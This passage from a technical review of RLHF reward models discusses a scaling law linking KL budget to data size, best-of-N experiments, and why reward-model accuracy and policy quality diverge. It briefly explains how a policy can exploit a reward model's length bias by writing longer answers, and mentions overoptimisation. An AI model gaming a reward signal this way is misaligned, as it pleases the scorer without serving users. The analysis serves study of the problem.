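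The law implies that a developer should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. It also implies that returns from more data diminish steeply. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by less than 40 per cent. Because p is hard to measure for real prompts, the law is more useful for predicting the shape of the curve than for setting a budget.

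To test the shape of the curve, Aouad and colleagues trained scalar reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying M from 600 to 300,000. They found the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 samples. A curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation with a 0.6B reward model, 98.9 per cent with 1.7B and 97.2 per cent with 4B. Curves based on M or √M fitted much worse. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well as the √(log M) curve, and with the 0.6B model the difference between them was not statistically significant.

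The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with reweighting the sampled responses by exp(score × constant), which approximates the solution to the KL-penalised objective. However, they did not train a policy, so the law remains untested for PPO and GRPO.

The bound does not depend on the size of the reward model and holds for any way of using the comparisons. In this simplified setting, a GPM trained on the same pairs has the same limit as a scalar model and can at best come closer to it. Attribute models can do better than this limit because their ratings add information. However, the setting assumes that each response has a single true reward, so it does not cover cyclic preferences. It also ignores what a backbone has learned in pretraining, which can help it judge responses unlike any in the data.

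### Why accuracy and policy quality can diverge

A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better policy in these experiments. In the RewardBench tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry accuracy rose from 74.9 per cent at 2B to 90.6 per cent at 8B. Training the policy with an 8B Bradley-Terry model instead of a 2B one raised its length-controlled score by 2.5 points with SPPO and 2.1 with GRPO, but lowered it by 1.8 with GPO. The policy trained by GPRL with a 2B GPM beat the one trained by GRPO with an 8B Bradley-Terry model by nine points, although the 2B GPM tested on RewardBench scored only 82.3 per cent.

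The GPRL runs used GPM with unit-length vectors and no gate. In the RewardBench tests of that design, going from one plane to three raised accuracy from 80.4 to 81.1 at 2B but lowered it from 91.1 to 90.7 at 8B. If Umer and colleagues' reward models behaved similarly, better predictions on fixed pairs cannot explain the policies' improvement of 11 to 12 points.

One reason for the divergence is that accuracy ignores the distances between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how long policy gradient training on a learned reward takes to raise the true reward by a given amount. It proves that if the reward model gives similar scores to all of the initial policy's responses, the objective is nearly flat and both rewards rise slowly. This can happen even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

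Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Reward model A scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one pair wrong. For a policy with one adjustable value (a logit) per response, the first gradient step changes each value in proportion to

probability × (score − mean score)

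With the same learning rate, the true reward initially rises 50 times faster under B than under A. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, however, A would lead the policy to the best response and B would lead it to the middle one. The less accurate model, B, can therefore be better for a short training run but worse for a long one.

GRPO removes the simplest version of this problem by dividing scores by the group's standard deviation. A's scores then have the same spread as B's, so small but accurate differences no longer slow training. Differences in overall scale therefore cannot explain why GPM did better than Bradley-Terry in the GPRL experiments, because both methods normalise their scores.

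The kind of errors a reward model makes also affects the policy trained on it. Two reward models may get the same benchmark score, each wrong on 10 per cent of the pairs, when one errs at random and the other errs whenever the worse answer is longer. A policy cannot easily exploit the random errors, because no change in its writing produces them consistently, but it can exploit the bias towards length by writing longer answers. As its answers get longer, they come to resemble the pairs on which the biased model fails, and the original 10 per cent becomes a poor estimate of that model's error rate.

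Razin and colleagues also proved that the best reward model can depend on the policy, since a reward model's scores may vary widely over one policy's responses and hardly at all over another's. The reliance on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is therefore a serious limitation of the GPM and GPRL results. Umer and colleagues applied GPRL to three other policies, using the 8B GPM. The length-controlled win rate reached 58.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 63.8 for Qwen3-8B and 74.3 for Gemma-2-9B, all well above the untrained policies. They did not train these policies with a Bradley-Terry reward, so the results do not show whether GPM's advantage extends to them. The closest comparison is with SimPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs. It had reached 72.4 per cent for Gemma-2-9B with pairs labelled by ArmoRM, only 1.9 points below GPRL.
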